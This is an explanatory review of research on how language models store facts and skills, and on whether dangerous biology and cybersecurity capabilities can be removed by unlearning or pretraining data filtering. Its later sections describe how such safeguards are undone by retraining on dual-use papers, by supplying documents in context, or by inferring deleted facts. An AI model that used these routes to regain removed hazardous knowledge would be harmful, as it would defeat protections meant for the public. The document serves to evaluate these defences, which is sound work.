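The amended theory predicts that a network will learn new material faster, and with less damage, if the material fits what it already knows. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi, 2026) shows a large head start for facts that a model has partly learned. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the identification codes of 800 medical terms, such as HP:0001251 for ataxia. Before training, they sampled 50 answers for each term. They counted the model as having latent knowledge of a code if at least one answer was right.

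The model learned the codes it already had a faint trace of in an average of 2.9 passes through the data, compared with 11.4 for the others. But the codes are arbitrary, so they can't fit general medical knowledge the way a new flying bird fits what a network has learned about birds. The result shows that a faint trace of a fact speeds up learning of that same fact. In a similar experiment with gene terms, the model was more likely to forget codes it already knew if training left them out. This is further evidence for the value of replay, though the comparison involved only 43 codes.

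Clemente, Ben Houidi and colleagues (*In Praise of Stubbornness*, 2025) came closer to testing the prediction. They taught language models 2,000 facts, followed by 1,000 facts about new subjects. In GPT-2 Small, accuracy on the first 2,000 stayed at about 93%. Teaching the model answers that contradicted the 1,000 newer facts then severely damaged its recall of the 2,000 original, unrelated facts. Even 10 to 100 contradictions could bring accuracy below 60%. GPT-2 XL and the 6-billion-weight GPT-J showed the same tendency.

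With ordinary fine-tuning, the contradictory facts took twice as many passes to learn. The extra training can't be the whole reason for the damage, because the damage also occurred with adapters trained for a fixed time on each kind of fact. A more likely cause is that the model initially gives the old answer a high probability, so the error is large and training changes the weights more.

This supports the prediction, with two reservations. The new facts may have been unusually easy, since in one example the mother tongue of "Sylvan Myrthil" is "Sylvan". Also, the contradictions replaced particular answers, whereas the penguin was an exception to a general pattern.

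Language models can remember facts that conflict with common knowledge longer than ordinary ones. In *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models*, Sun, Miller and colleagues (2024) inserted strange paragraphs into the fine-tuning data of Google's PaLM models, which had up to 24 billion weights. The models still recalled keywords from these paragraphs 10,000 training steps after last seeing them, but forgot ordinary and scrambled paragraphs with the same keywords much sooner. This doesn't contradict the prediction, which concerns how quickly a model learns a fact and what that learning disrupts. Surprising paragraphs may last longer because they cause larger changes to the weights.

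The strange paragraphs disrupted other answers much more than the ordinary and scrambled versions did. After learning from one that mammals arrived on Earth 79 million years ago, the model also used 79 for how fast mammals run and how far they travel. *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (2025) describes a model that learned from one text that joy is associated with vermilion, and then gave vermilion as the color of human skin, polluted water and sand. The best predictor of such spillover was the probability the model had given the keyword before training, with a threshold at about one in a thousand.

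## Widely shared and narrowly used directions in the weights

The experiments so far compared a transformer's weights by component, such as attention or the MLP layers. The fourth prediction is about how much of the training text uses them. Rare and arbitrary facts should depend on weights that few texts use, while common facts and general skills should depend on weights that many texts share. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) came close to testing this in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*. They deleted the least widely used parts of some MLP weights in a language model and measured which abilities suffered.

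### Sharp for one passage, flat on average

A single weight usually takes part in many computations, so the researchers looked at directions instead. A direction is a way of changing many weights together in fixed proportions, such as raising one weight by 2 for every 1 that another falls. Loss curvature is how sharply the loss rises when the weights move in a given direction. In a trained model, where the loss has almost no slope left, a small move of size *s* raises it by about:

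rise in loss = ½ × curvature × *s*²

Earlier studies had linked high curvature to memorization. A slight change to the weights involved can stop a model from reproducing a passage exactly, while general patterns tend to survive small changes. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports a similar link in image generators, using curvature with respect to the input instead of the weights. Curvature was higher in models that had memorized many of their training images than in models that had memorized almost none.

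Those studies measured curvature one example at a time. Merullo and colleagues averaged it over many examples, and the relationship reversed. Suppose a model trains on 100 passages and has two directions in its weights. All the passages use the first, perhaps for grammar, and only one passage, which the model has memorized, uses the second.

| | Shared direction | Memorizing direction |
|---|---|---|
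| Curvature for the memorized passage | 2 | 50 |
| Curvature for each of the other 99 | 2 | 0 |
| Average curvature | 2 | 0.5 |
| Rise in the memorized passage's loss after a move of 0.2 | 0.04 | 1.0 |
| Rise in the average loss after the same move | 0.04 | 0.01 |

The second direction is by far the sharper one for the memorized passage, but it is the flatter one on average because moving along it affects only that passage. If the model memorized other passages through separate directions, those would also look flat on average. Deleting the flattest directions should therefore remove many memorized passages at once, without anyone having to list them.

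The example also shows why a passage's frequency should matter. If the memorized passage appeared four times among the 100, the average curvature of its direction would be 4 × 50 ÷ 100, or 2. It would then look as widely used as the direction for grammar, and the deletion would not remove it.

### Estimating curvature in a large model

A table of 4,000 by 11,000 weights contains 44 million weights. A complete description of its curvature needs a number for every pair of weights, or about 2 quadrillion numbers. Merullo and colleagues used an approximation called K-FAC (Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature), which needs about 137 million numbers.

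It relies on the fact that the slope of the loss for any one weight is a product of two numbers. One is the activation *a* that enters the table at that weight's input. The other is the error signal *g* at its output, meaning how much the loss would change if that output changed. Averaging products of these slopes over many tokens gives a matrix called the Fisher information, *F*, which measures average curvature. K-FAC averages the inputs and the error signals separately:

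*F* ≈ *G* ⊗ *A*

Here *A* is the average of *aa*ᵀ, which describes how the inputs vary together, and *G* is the average of *gg*ᵀ, which does the same for the error signals. The symbol ⊗ means every entry of *G* multiplies every entry of *A*. The approximation treats inputs and error signals as unrelated, which is not quite true. The error signals come from tokens sampled from the model's own predictions, so the approximation doesn't need labeled data.

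Each direction now pairs one pattern of inputs with one pattern of outputs, and its curvature is the product of the two patterns' strengths. Suppose a table has input patterns of strength 9 and 1 and output patterns of strength 4 and 1. Its four directions have curvatures of 36, 9, 4 and 1, which add up to 50. The first direction alone holds 72% of this total, so setting the other three to zero can still keep at least 60% of the curvature.

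### What the edit removed

Merullo and colleagues estimated curvature in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model, whose training data is public, using about 20 million tokens. In layer 22, the flattest half of the input directions responded 23% more strongly to memorized passages than to ordinary text, while the sharpest tenth responded 26% more strongly to ordinary text.

They then edited the MLP weights in layers 23 to 25 of the model's 32 layers, keeping 60% of the curvature in the tables that read from the running vector. To measure recitation, they gave the model the first 64 tokens of passages it had memorized and checked whether it produced the next 48 exactly. The edit reduced its success rate from 99.9% to 3.4%. On famous historical quotations, which the researchers hadn't used to tune the edit, the rate fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. After "Double, double toil and trouble", the original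 model continued with the line about fire and cauldron, while the edited one repeated "toil and trouble". The edited model still recited the opening of the US Constitution, as expected for a text that appears very often.

The edit made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text. Perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, rose from 19.0 to 22.8, an increase in loss of about 0.18 per token.

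The researchers compared their edit with BalancedSubnet, which learns to switch off individual weights using a list of passages to forget. BalancedSubnet reduced recitation to 6.0% on the training passages but left it at 60.0% on the quotations. A simpler edit used singular value decomposition, which ranks directions by how much they contribute to the table of weights, without using any data. It did slightly better than the researchers' curvature edit on the training passages, at 3.0%, and slightly worse on the quotations, at 17.5%, with a perplexity of 22.5. In a 1-billion-parameter model, the curvature edit did clearly better on the quotations, reducing recitation to 27.7%, compared with 39.6% for the simpler edit. The simpler edit's success may mean that the two rankings overlap, but it weakens the 7-billion-parameter result as evidence for curvature in particular.

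Recitation suffered far more than most other abilities:

| Kind of task | Share of original performance kept | Example, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% | Evaluating true-or-false expressions: 76.4 to 81.2 |
| Open-book questions | 93–99% | TriviaQA with a source article: 76.0 to 72.0 |
| Closed-book facts | 74–86% | TriviaQA without the article: 78.0 to 64.8 |
| Mathematics | 66–74% | GSM8K, school word problems: 67.5 to 44.7 |
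| Recitation | 3–16% | Memorized training passages: 99.9 to 3.4 |

The two TriviaQA scores are the most useful to compare. The edited model could usually still find the answer when it was in the context, so the edit had mainly damaged its ability to recall the answer from its weights.

The gains in logic may not mean better reasoning. In Merullo and colleagues' example of an improvement, the original and edited models both wrongly evaluated "False or not True" as true. The edited model reached the right final answer only because it then joined the parts with "and", while the original used "or".

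### Which facts suffered most

The edit affected some facts much more than others, consistent with the fourth prediction. Across 26 factual relations, accuracy changed by only a few points for common ones, such as a country's largest city or a band's lead singer. For one of the rarest, a company's chief executive, accuracy fell 78% from its original level.

However, the researchers ranked the relations by how readily an earlier model, trained on different text, had formed a simple internal representation of them. This roughly follows frequency, but they didn't count how often each fact appeared. The relations also differ in other ways. A country's largest city is often its capital, so a model can sometimes guess it. Companies change their chief executives, so the training text contains conflicting answers. The experiment didn't vary rarity and arbitrariness separately.

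Rare facts might also disappear first under any kind of damage because the model stores them weakly. Studies of compression suggest this is at least part of the explanation. Developers compress models by pruning, which deletes some of the weights, or by quantization, which rounds them. *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression* (2026) finds that both remove rare answers first. It compares this order of loss to that in semantic dementia, a disease in which people gradually lose their knowledge of concepts, but says the mechanisms may differ.

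*Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (2026) describes a more direct test, in which rounding a model's activations made it lose the facts that few other models knew but keep most of those that all the others knew. Giving the rounding errors random signs did about as much damage. Random errors don't single out narrowly used directions, so the loss of rare facts doesn't by itself show that those directions store them. A better test would check whether Merullo and colleagues' edit hurts rare facts more than an equally damaging edit in random directions.

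*The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression* (2026), however, reports that rare facts in the PopQA test kept a larger share of their original accuracy than common ones in 104 of 105 combinations of model and compression setting. On a second test, the pattern was weaker and less consistent. The studies' results may differ partly because they count answers differently. An overall score combines lost answers with newly correct ones, and a few lucky gains matter more where the original score was low. Counting only lost answers excludes those gains.

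*How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) studies features, which are recurring patterns extracted from a model's activations. In three families of models, rarely active features survived pruning better than common ones. The paper proposes that common features occupy heavily shared weights, while rare ones rely on specific weights that overlap less. This is close to the fourth prediction, but the paper concludes that narrow storage protects rare features from pruning. Rare facts could still be lost when related features survive, because a surviving feature doesn't guarantee that the model can still give the right answer.

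The other half of the prediction is that common facts rely on widely shared weights, so changing those weights for other purposes should put common facts at risk. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) finds some evidence of this in four models. When researchers changed one fact, the model was more likely to start getting a connected fact wrong if the connected fact's answer was popular, meaning many other facts led to it. Common facts may therefore be more exposed than rare ones when someone edits a related fact, though rare facts may be more exposed when someone deletes flat directions.

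### Why arithmetic behaves like recall

Arithmetic is a skill by the definition used here, because its procedures work on new numbers, but the edit damaged it more than it damaged factual recall. In one word problem, the edited model wrote the same steps as the original model, then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Its score on the mathematics questions of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, fell from 23.4% to 15.8%, while its score on the computer science questions stayed at about 26%. Its score on a test of counting objects fell from 62.4% to 39.6%.

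The model may have memorized many of its sums. Goodfire's *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature* compares this to people who rely on multiplication tables for mental arithmetic. If the original model could also do sums absent from its training data, and the edit broke those too, memorized answers couldn't be the whole explanation.

A second possibility is that models do arithmetic by combining many partial rules. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, searched four language models for the hidden units that matter for problems such as 226 − 68. About 200 units in each of the middle and late MLP layers, or 1.5% of the layer, were enough for the model to answer correctly. One of these units raised the score of every answer between 150 and 180. If another favored answers ending in 8, only 158, 168 and 178 would get support from both. Enough of these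 units together single out 158. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics" and argue that it is neither a proper algorithm nor memorization. About 45% of the important units for each operation, such as subtraction, mattered only for that operation.

A third possibility is that only a few weights carry out a general procedure for addition. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found such a procedure in Llama-3.1-8B. To find the month six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. It uses the same 28 hidden units, about 0.2% of the MLP in layer 18, to add numbers, months, weekdays and hours. These units represent numbers as positions on circles, much like the network that Nanda and colleagues trained on modular addition, but their cycles have lengths such as 2, 5 and 10, which suit decimal numbers.

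To check that this was one procedure, Feucht and colleagues copied part of the model's activations from one problem into another. Copying from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months tended to produce February. In the other direction, copying from the question about August tended to produce 14, or sometimes 114. Even when the model named the wrong month, as with 20 months after October, the copying often showed that it had calculated the right sum. But to change the answer by moving the positions on the circles, the researchers had to make the signal many times stronger than normal. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* calls the explanation "compelling, but incomplete".

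The second and third explanations may both be partly right, since the mechanism could vary between models or between operations in one model. In both explanations, a small number of units carry out rules. Most text contains no sums, so directions used only for arithmetic would look flat on average even if they worked for every pair of numbers. No one has shown that OLMo-2 contains Llama's addition procedure or that the edit damaged it.

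Arithmetic might be fragile because one wrong digit spoils an answer, but that can't easily explain the whole result. BalancedSubnet raised perplexity slightly more than the curvature edit did, but lowered the score on school word problems only from 67.5 to 61.0. Arithmetic problems also activated the flat directions unusually strongly before the edit. This suggests that the curvature edit removed something arithmetic relies on, whether stored sums or a narrowly used skill.

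Deleting narrowly used weights won't neatly separate facts from skills if a skill can depend on those weights. Curvature measures how much of the sampled text uses a direction, so deleting low-curvature directions can remove a procedure that works perfectly but rarely comes up, while keeping a widely repeated quotation.

### Limits of the method and later tests

The method needs no list of passages to forget, but Merullo and colleagues used known memorized passages to choose which layers to edit and how much to remove. They tried many combinations and kept the one that worked best. They didn't test for rebound, the return of removed knowledge after further training, but they expect that memorized material would probably resurface. Even without further training, changing where a passage started in the prompt raised the average length of the edited model's exact matches from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens,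 so some of the memorized text had survived.

The researchers also applied the method to an image classifier they had trained with random labels on a tenth of its images. After the edit, the model gave those images their random labels 3.5% of the time, down from 81.6%, and their correct labels 66.5% of the time, up from 10.5%. Its accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%, so the memorized labels had been interfering with what it had learned about the images.

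In *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on small models, where they could calculate each layer's Fisher information exactly. One network had memorized labels for 500 images of random noise alongside 50,000 real ones. When they kept only the 45 sharpest directions in its first layer, it classified real images almost as well as before but gave the memorized label for fewer than 30% of the noise images. In the last layer, no cutoff separated the real images from the noise.

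In a network trained with some wrong labels, directions estimated from only the correctly labeled images separated correctly labeled and mislabeled images more clearly than directions estimated from the full training set. This matters for language models because nobody has a version of their training text with all the memorized material removed.

A small transformer first learned to work out new numerical relationships from examples in its context, but this skill faded during training as the model came to rely on the particular relationships in its training data. Deleting flat directions from an MLP layer made the model worse at the memorized relationships and recovered about half of its lost ability with new ones. The same deletion in an attention layer only did harm. This fits the other evidence that MLP layers do much of the memorizing.

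Bernstein and colleagues also explain mathematically how such a deletion can remove something useful. In their simplified linear model, some input features predict the label, while others are "barcodes", random numbers that identify an example but reveal nothing about its label. A model trained on partly wrong labels uses the barcodes to memorize the errors, so deleting the barcodes' weights makes it better on new data. But if the method has to find the barcodes by their low curvature, it can spare a useful feature only if the feature's variance is greater than:

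1 + √(*d* ÷ (*n* − *r*))

There are *n* training examples, *r* useful features and *d* barcode features, each of which has a variance of 1. When *d* = 100 and *n* − *r* = 400, the threshold for a useful feature's strength is 1.5. A useful feature below the threshold mixes with the noise, and the deletion removes part of it. Arithmetic in a language model could be a weak feature because it is useful but rare.

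Work on unlearning also supports the idea that flat directions matter little to most of what a model knows. *CurvDelta* (2026) measured curvature on the knowledge to be kept and changed the weights only in directions that were flat for it. This gave a better balance between forgetting and preserving other abilities than using the same number of sharp or random directions.

### What pruning removes first

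Pruning offers a partly independent test, because common methods remove the weights that matter least to a layer's output on a sample of text. Those are likely to include many narrowly used weights. Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023), in *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, pruned six models with up to 33 billion parameters and found how much they could remove before accuracy fell by 5% of its original value. The limits varied with where the answer came from:

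| Task | Share of weights removable |
|---|---|
| Recalling trivia from the weights | 30% |
| Answering trivia with the evidence in the context | 50% |
| Following a context that contradicts a known fact | 70% |
| Learning a simple classification rule from examples in the context | 60% |

Separately trained smaller models showed the same pattern as pruned ones, so it wasn't a side effect of the pruning method. The pattern also fits estimates of how many bits a weight can hold, since a model with fewer weights can store fewer facts, while a procedure for reading the context takes a fixed amount of space. But Jin and colleagues compared only recall and use of the context, so their results don't cover skills such as multi-step calculation.

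Later studies disagree about whether compression damages knowledge or reasoning more. *When Reasoning Meets Compression* (2025) describes a 70-billion-parameter reasoning model that lost its ability to answer closed-book questions after 30 to 40% of its weights were removed, before its performance on competition mathematics collapsed. But von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026) conclude in *UniComp* that compression mostly preserves knowledge and damages reasoning. After they removed half the weights of Llama-3.1-8B with one common method, it kept 84% of its score on knowledge tests and 40% on reasoning tests. Its accuracy on school word problems fell from 76.8% to 19.5%.

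Much of that difference probably comes from the test formats. The knowledge tests were multiple-choice, so a model that had lost all its knowledge could still score points by guessing. On MMLU, accuracy fell from 61.4% to 40.6%. Subtracting the 25% expected from guessing leaves 36.4 points before pruning and 15.6 after, so the model kept 43% of its advantage over chance, close to the 40% for reasoning. In the two reasoning tests where scores fell most, the model also had to write out its own answers and calculate correctly at every step. *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order* likewise finds that answer format affects how well an ability survives as much as the task does, and recommends comparing abilities only within one format.

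### A direction between recall and reasoning

Models also represent recall and reasoning differently while they run. Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, recorded the running vector at the end of each question, just before the model began to answer. They averaged these vectors over questions that call for reasoning, such as school word problems, and over questions that call for recall, such as the capital of the United States. The difference between the two averages gave them a direction in the activations:

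*r* = average vector for reasoning questions − average vector for recall questions

The direction separated the two kinds of question in models from four families, across several subjects and in both English and Chinese. As in the curvature results, there was no sharp boundary between the two kinds. GPT-4o's ratings of how much reasoning each question needed had a rank correlation with the question's position along the direction of 0.84 in one model and 0.75 in another. Programming tasks, which need both recall and reasoning, fell near the middle.

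Hong and colleagues then added a multiple of *r* to the models' running vectors as they processed each question. Pushing toward reasoning improved scores on reasoning questions, and pushing toward recall improved scores on recall questions. The direction therefore affects what the models do, although the researchers chose how hard to push separately for each kind of task.

The direction Hong and colleagues found exists in temporary activations, so it doesn't show that the model stores facts and skills in different weights. It could help the model choose between procedures that share many of the same weights. Math word problems lie at the reasoning end of this direction, but Merullo and colleagues' edit damaged the same kind of problem more than it damaged factual recall. The model may use widely shared weights to work out the steps of a word problem and narrowly used ones to add the numbers.

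## Whether dangerous capabilities depend on facts or on skills

Suppose a developer could delete any chosen fact from a model's weights and leave everything else intact. The model would become safer only if the danger came from facts. The full case for clean removal has four premises:

1. The danger depends on specific knowledge, such as details about particular pathogens.
2. The model holds that knowledge apart from its general abilities.
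3. Knowledge that a developer removes stays removed.
4. The model can't regain it by reasoning from what it still knows or by reading it somewhere.

The experiments on storage and curvature partly support the second premise. Whether the third holds depends on the method of removal. Whether the first and last hold depends mostly on what an attacker would need from a model, which differs between biology and cybersecurity.

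### What WMDP measures

Researchers often estimate a model's dangerous knowledge with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark*. It originally had 4,157 four-option multiple-choice questions: 1,520 on biology, 2,225 on cybersecurity and 412 on chemistry. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) describes a somewhat smaller version.

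Publishing dangerous questions would help attackers, so the public questions cover related material, such as precursors or components of hazardous knowledge. To test whether this substitute works, Li and colleagues used 122 biology questions that they had withheld as too sensitive. Two models scored about the same on the withheld questions as on the public ones, both before and after the researchers suppressed the models' knowledge of biology.

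WMDP doesn't test whether a model can use what it knows, so a high-scoring model may still be unable to combine its knowledge into the steps needed to make a weapon, as Li and colleagues note. They consider a low score more informative, because a model without the knowledge probably can't help much. But as with MMLU, a low score doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone. In *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs*, Yoon, Jun and No (2026) classify WMDP as a test of suppression rather than deletion.

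In cybersecurity, the test also measures skill. About 49% of the original questions ask the model to review code or interpret network traffic. A model can do this with code it has never seen, so lowering its score on these questions partly means making it worse at reading code.

### Laboratory knowledge that people rarely write down

Biology fits the first premise better, because much of the sensitive detail appears in a small set of specialized papers. But laboratory work also requires tacit knowledge, which people learn through practice and seldom write down. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* describes the difficulty of acquiring this knowledge as one of the barriers that have kept misuse rare.

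SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety published the Virology Capabilities Test in 2025 to measure this kind of knowledge. Its 322 questions, developed with 57 virologists, are about troubleshooting practical laboratory work. According to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and did better than 94% of the experts on questions matched to their fields. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives scores of 48.3% to 61% for 13 models on a newer test about human pathogens, compared with 31% for experts.

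Models have done worse when they had to write their own answers. For the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI put serious errors into 108 common laboratory protocols, described the failed results and asked models how to fix the procedure. All the models it tested scored below 42%, the median score of 19 scientists with PhDs, although they beat the human average on a separate set of virology questions. Those models are now old, but the contrast shows how much the format matters. Neither kind of test measures whether a novice could carry out the advice.

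It is also unclear how models learned to troubleshoot. The advice may be in their training data, scattered through methods sections and forum posts. If so, removing enough of that text might remove the ability. Or models may work it out from general knowledge of biology, which a developer would want to keep. Comparing troubleshooting scores for models trained with and without the specialized text would help settle this.

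### Attacks that depend on programming skill

Cybersecurity fits the first premise much less well. In April 2026 Anthropic gave only selected companies access to its Claude Mythos Preview model because the model could find and exploit software flaws. Logan Graham, who leads the company's team for testing such risks, told Axios that the model had the skills of an advanced security researcher and attributed this to its reasoning (*Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks*, 2026).

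In one test, Anthropic had its models try to exploit the part of the Firefox browser that runs JavaScript. An earlier model, Opus 4.6, produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times (Artificial Intelligence Pulse, 2026). Anthropic attributed this to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, not to explicit training in security. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* also concluded that the model was a major advance in developing exploits.

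Facts could still matter, since the web text used to train a model includes a great deal about past attacks. But *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic was most worried by the model's ability to turn flaws into components of an attack and combine them into a complete one. This ability is a skill in the sense used here, because it works on flaws nobody has described before. It also overlaps heavily with the skills programmers use to find and fix bugs, so removing it would make the model worse at ordinary software work.

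### Training without the dangerous text

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested what happens when a model never learns the dangerous material. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, the last 50 billion of which contained extra scientific and instructional text. One model was trained on all of this text. For the others, they compiled 6,178 terms from papers on dual-use biology (biology with both beneficial and harmful uses) and flagged every document that contained at least two of them.

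A strong filter removed every flagged document, about 8% of the web text and 9% of the documents in the final stage. A weaker filter did the same to the web text, but in the final stage a classifier reviewed the flagged documents and restored about half of them. Both filters removed a lot of harmless text. In one check on labeled documents, the list of terms flagged 98% of the dual-use documents, but more than half of the documents it flagged were not dual-use.

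WMDP had to be corrected before it could show the effect. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions, and three other models scored 50 to 55% when they saw only the answer options. The researchers therefore dropped the 405 questions that all three models got right this way. They also ran a version that doesn't show the model the list of options and instead compares the probability it gives each answer separately.

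| Test | No filter | Strong filter | Weaker filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology without guessable questions | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| WMDP biology with options hidden | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| MMLU | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| Average of MMLU and three other general tests | 56.0% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

With the options hidden, the filtered models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing, and their general scores barely changed. The weaker filter's higher average comes almost entirely from one test, in which models predict a passage's last word. Scores on that test also rose by 8 to 10 points when the researchers gave models extra training on multiple-choice questions, so the gain probably has little to do with filtering out biology. The same training raised WMDP scores by only about 2 points with or without filtering, so the filtered model's lower score wasn't due to unfamiliarity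 with the format.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the models the missing material by training them on dual-use papers for 10,000 steps (305 million tokens), which took about 17 hours on two processors. They also tried manipulating the models' internal activations. In all but one comparison, the filtered models resisted these attempts better than models that had learned the material and then had it suppressed. Training on unrelated Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a trained model's activations on dangerous text, but it didn't give the filtered models the missing knowledge.

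This is much better resistance than earlier methods achieved, but 305 million tokens is less than 0.1% of the original training. The researchers acknowledge that anyone able to run 100 steps could run thousands. They expect good training material to be harder to get than computing power, and note that creating WMDP and its datasets cost more than $200,000.

### Supplying the missing information

Filtering gave no protection when the information was in the context window. The researchers had another model write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of dual-use papers. When given the abstracts, the filtered models and the unfiltered one all did well. The filtered models lacked the facts but could still find answers in a text. Similarly, OLMo-2 mostly kept its open-book scores after Merullo and colleagues deleted its flattest directions.

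Adding circuit breaking made the filtered models fail these questions even when the prompt contained the answer. But further training on dual-use text removed that protection, and no combination of defenses resisted an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the abstract.

The researchers deliberately made the test easy, asking for questions that a nonexpert could answer trivially from the abstract. It shows that a filtered model can answer simple questions about a text it is given, but not that it could combine dozens of papers into a workable plan. A 6.9-billion-parameter model with no training in following instructions probably couldn't do that, filtered or not. A current model with a search tool might, so the experiment probably understates how much supplied documents can make up for missing knowledge.

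### Working out a deleted fact

A model may also be able to infer a fact that a developer deleted. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that no longer recalls that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings but still knows who their parents are. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) had proposed a stricter standard, deep unlearning, which requires that the deleted fact no longer follow from the facts that remain.

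Meeting this standard means deleting some supporting facts too. Suppose the model holds four of them, with these levels of confidence:

- Arthur is Ron's father (0.9)
- Arthur is Ginny's father (0.7)
- Molly is Ron's mother (0.8)
- Molly is Ginny's mother (0.95)

Either parent is enough to show that Ron and Ginny are siblings, so the developer has to break both chains. Wang and colleagues choose the set of deletions with the lowest total confidence, because they assume that deleting facts with higher confidence does more harm. In this example, that set is Arthur's link to Ginny and Molly's link to Ron, with a total confidence of 1.5. The model would keep one parent link for each child.

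They tested this on 100 facts from the Harry Potter books, using several removal methods. One method gave these results on the 31-billion-parameter Gemma4-31B-Base:

| Facts removed | Chains broken (0 = none, 1 = all) | Answers about nearby facts unchanged | Reasoning test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100% | 81.4% |
| The 100 targets | 0.39 | 92.6% | 77.8% |
| Targets and all supporting facts found | 1.00 | 19.6% | 66.2% |
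| Targets and the cheapest set | 0.58 | 84.4% | 74.4% |

Removing all the supporting facts blocked the inferences but destroyed most of what the model knew about the surrounding subject. Removing the least damaging set left many chains of inference intact. The compromise worked better on Qwen3.5-27B, where it scored 0.88 for broken chains and left 89% of nearby answers unchanged. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) describes the same conflict. When a model kept more than 80% of the facts around a target, most of the ways to infer the target also remained.

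These experiments probably overstate the problem for an average fact, because Wang and colleagues chose the targets with the most supporting chains. Their score also measures whether the supporting facts survive, not whether the model combines them. A model that reasons at length is more likely to combine them, so *REDaCT* (2026) requires removal to work on the model's written reasoning as well as its final answers.

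If a model has stored who Ron and Ginny's parents are, it can derive their relationship, so that relationship isn't a fact by the definition used here. Better reasoning can't recover an arbitrary detail, such as a measured value that follows from no general principle. The model would have to get that value from a text or from a repeat of the measurement. How well removal works as models' reasoning improves therefore depends on how much of the dangerous knowledge is arbitrary, which none of these experiments measured.

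### Skills that come from many documents

Filtering requires someone to identify the documents that teach the unwanted ability. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found that this is easier for facts than for reasoning. They asked models with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematics questions each, and estimated how much each of 5 million training documents had contributed to the answers. The estimate is:

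influence = −(∇*f*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*

Here ∇*L* is the slope of the loss on the document, ∇*f* is the slope of the log-probability of the model's answer, and *H* is the curvature of the training loss. The result approximates how much more probable the answer would become if the document had more weight in training.

For factual questions, the answer appeared among the 500 most influential documents 55% of the time in the smaller model and 30% in the larger. For mathematics questions, it almost never did. A document that helped with one mathematics problem tended to help with others of the same type, often because it demonstrated the method in formulas or code. The models also drew on a broader set of documents for mathematics, so each one had less influence.

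Ruis and colleagues studied only three kinds of simple mathematics and considered only the MLP weights. But if the pattern extends to programming, a model doesn't learn to find software flaws from any small set of documents. Developers could filter out accounts of known attacks, but the model would still learn to understand unfamiliar code from millions of ordinary programs.

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering has a similar limit, working for precise knowledge from a small share of documents but not for behavior such as a willingness to comply with harmful requests. When they tested 1.7-billion-parameter models from another project, filtering out toxic text gave little protection against retraining and made the models easier to manipulate with example prompts.

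Yoon, Jun and No make a related argument about what they call derived capabilities. Suppose a developer trains a model on mathematical solutions without permission and later has to remove their influence. The model might stop reproducing the solutions but remain better at mathematics because of them. In their view, the removal succeeds only if the model behaves like one that never saw the data, which could mean losing the improvement too. They accept that withholding answers is often enough for safety. But a developer who wants to remove a dangerous skill faces the same difficulty, because the model might stop reproducing the material it was trained on and still keep the skill.

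### Removal as a way to raise costs

Better reasoning and search tools weaken the fourth premise, but removing dangerous knowledge can still be worthwhile if it makes misuse harder. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, who developed a way to confine such knowledge to removable modules, concede that an advanced model might work out dangerous instructions after reading enough virology. But they argue that the model would have to process perhaps millions of tokens, and that a company running it on its own servers could notice the material and intervene.

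Nobody can monitor a model this way once its weights are public. An attacker can then supply documents freely, and the other main expense is retraining the model. In *DETER* (2026), Glarou and Jaggi made retraining more expensive by actively suppressing medical knowledge during pretraining. To catch up with an unfiltered model, their 1-billion-parameter model needed over 20 times as much medical text as a model that had only been filtered. Size alone doesn't seem to overcome filtering. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites experiments on language models with up to 1.8 billion parameters, where filtering reduced larger models' performance on the removed subject more than smaller models'. But these results concern what a model knows without help, so they are weak evidence of what a much stronger model could do with the relevant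 papers in its context.

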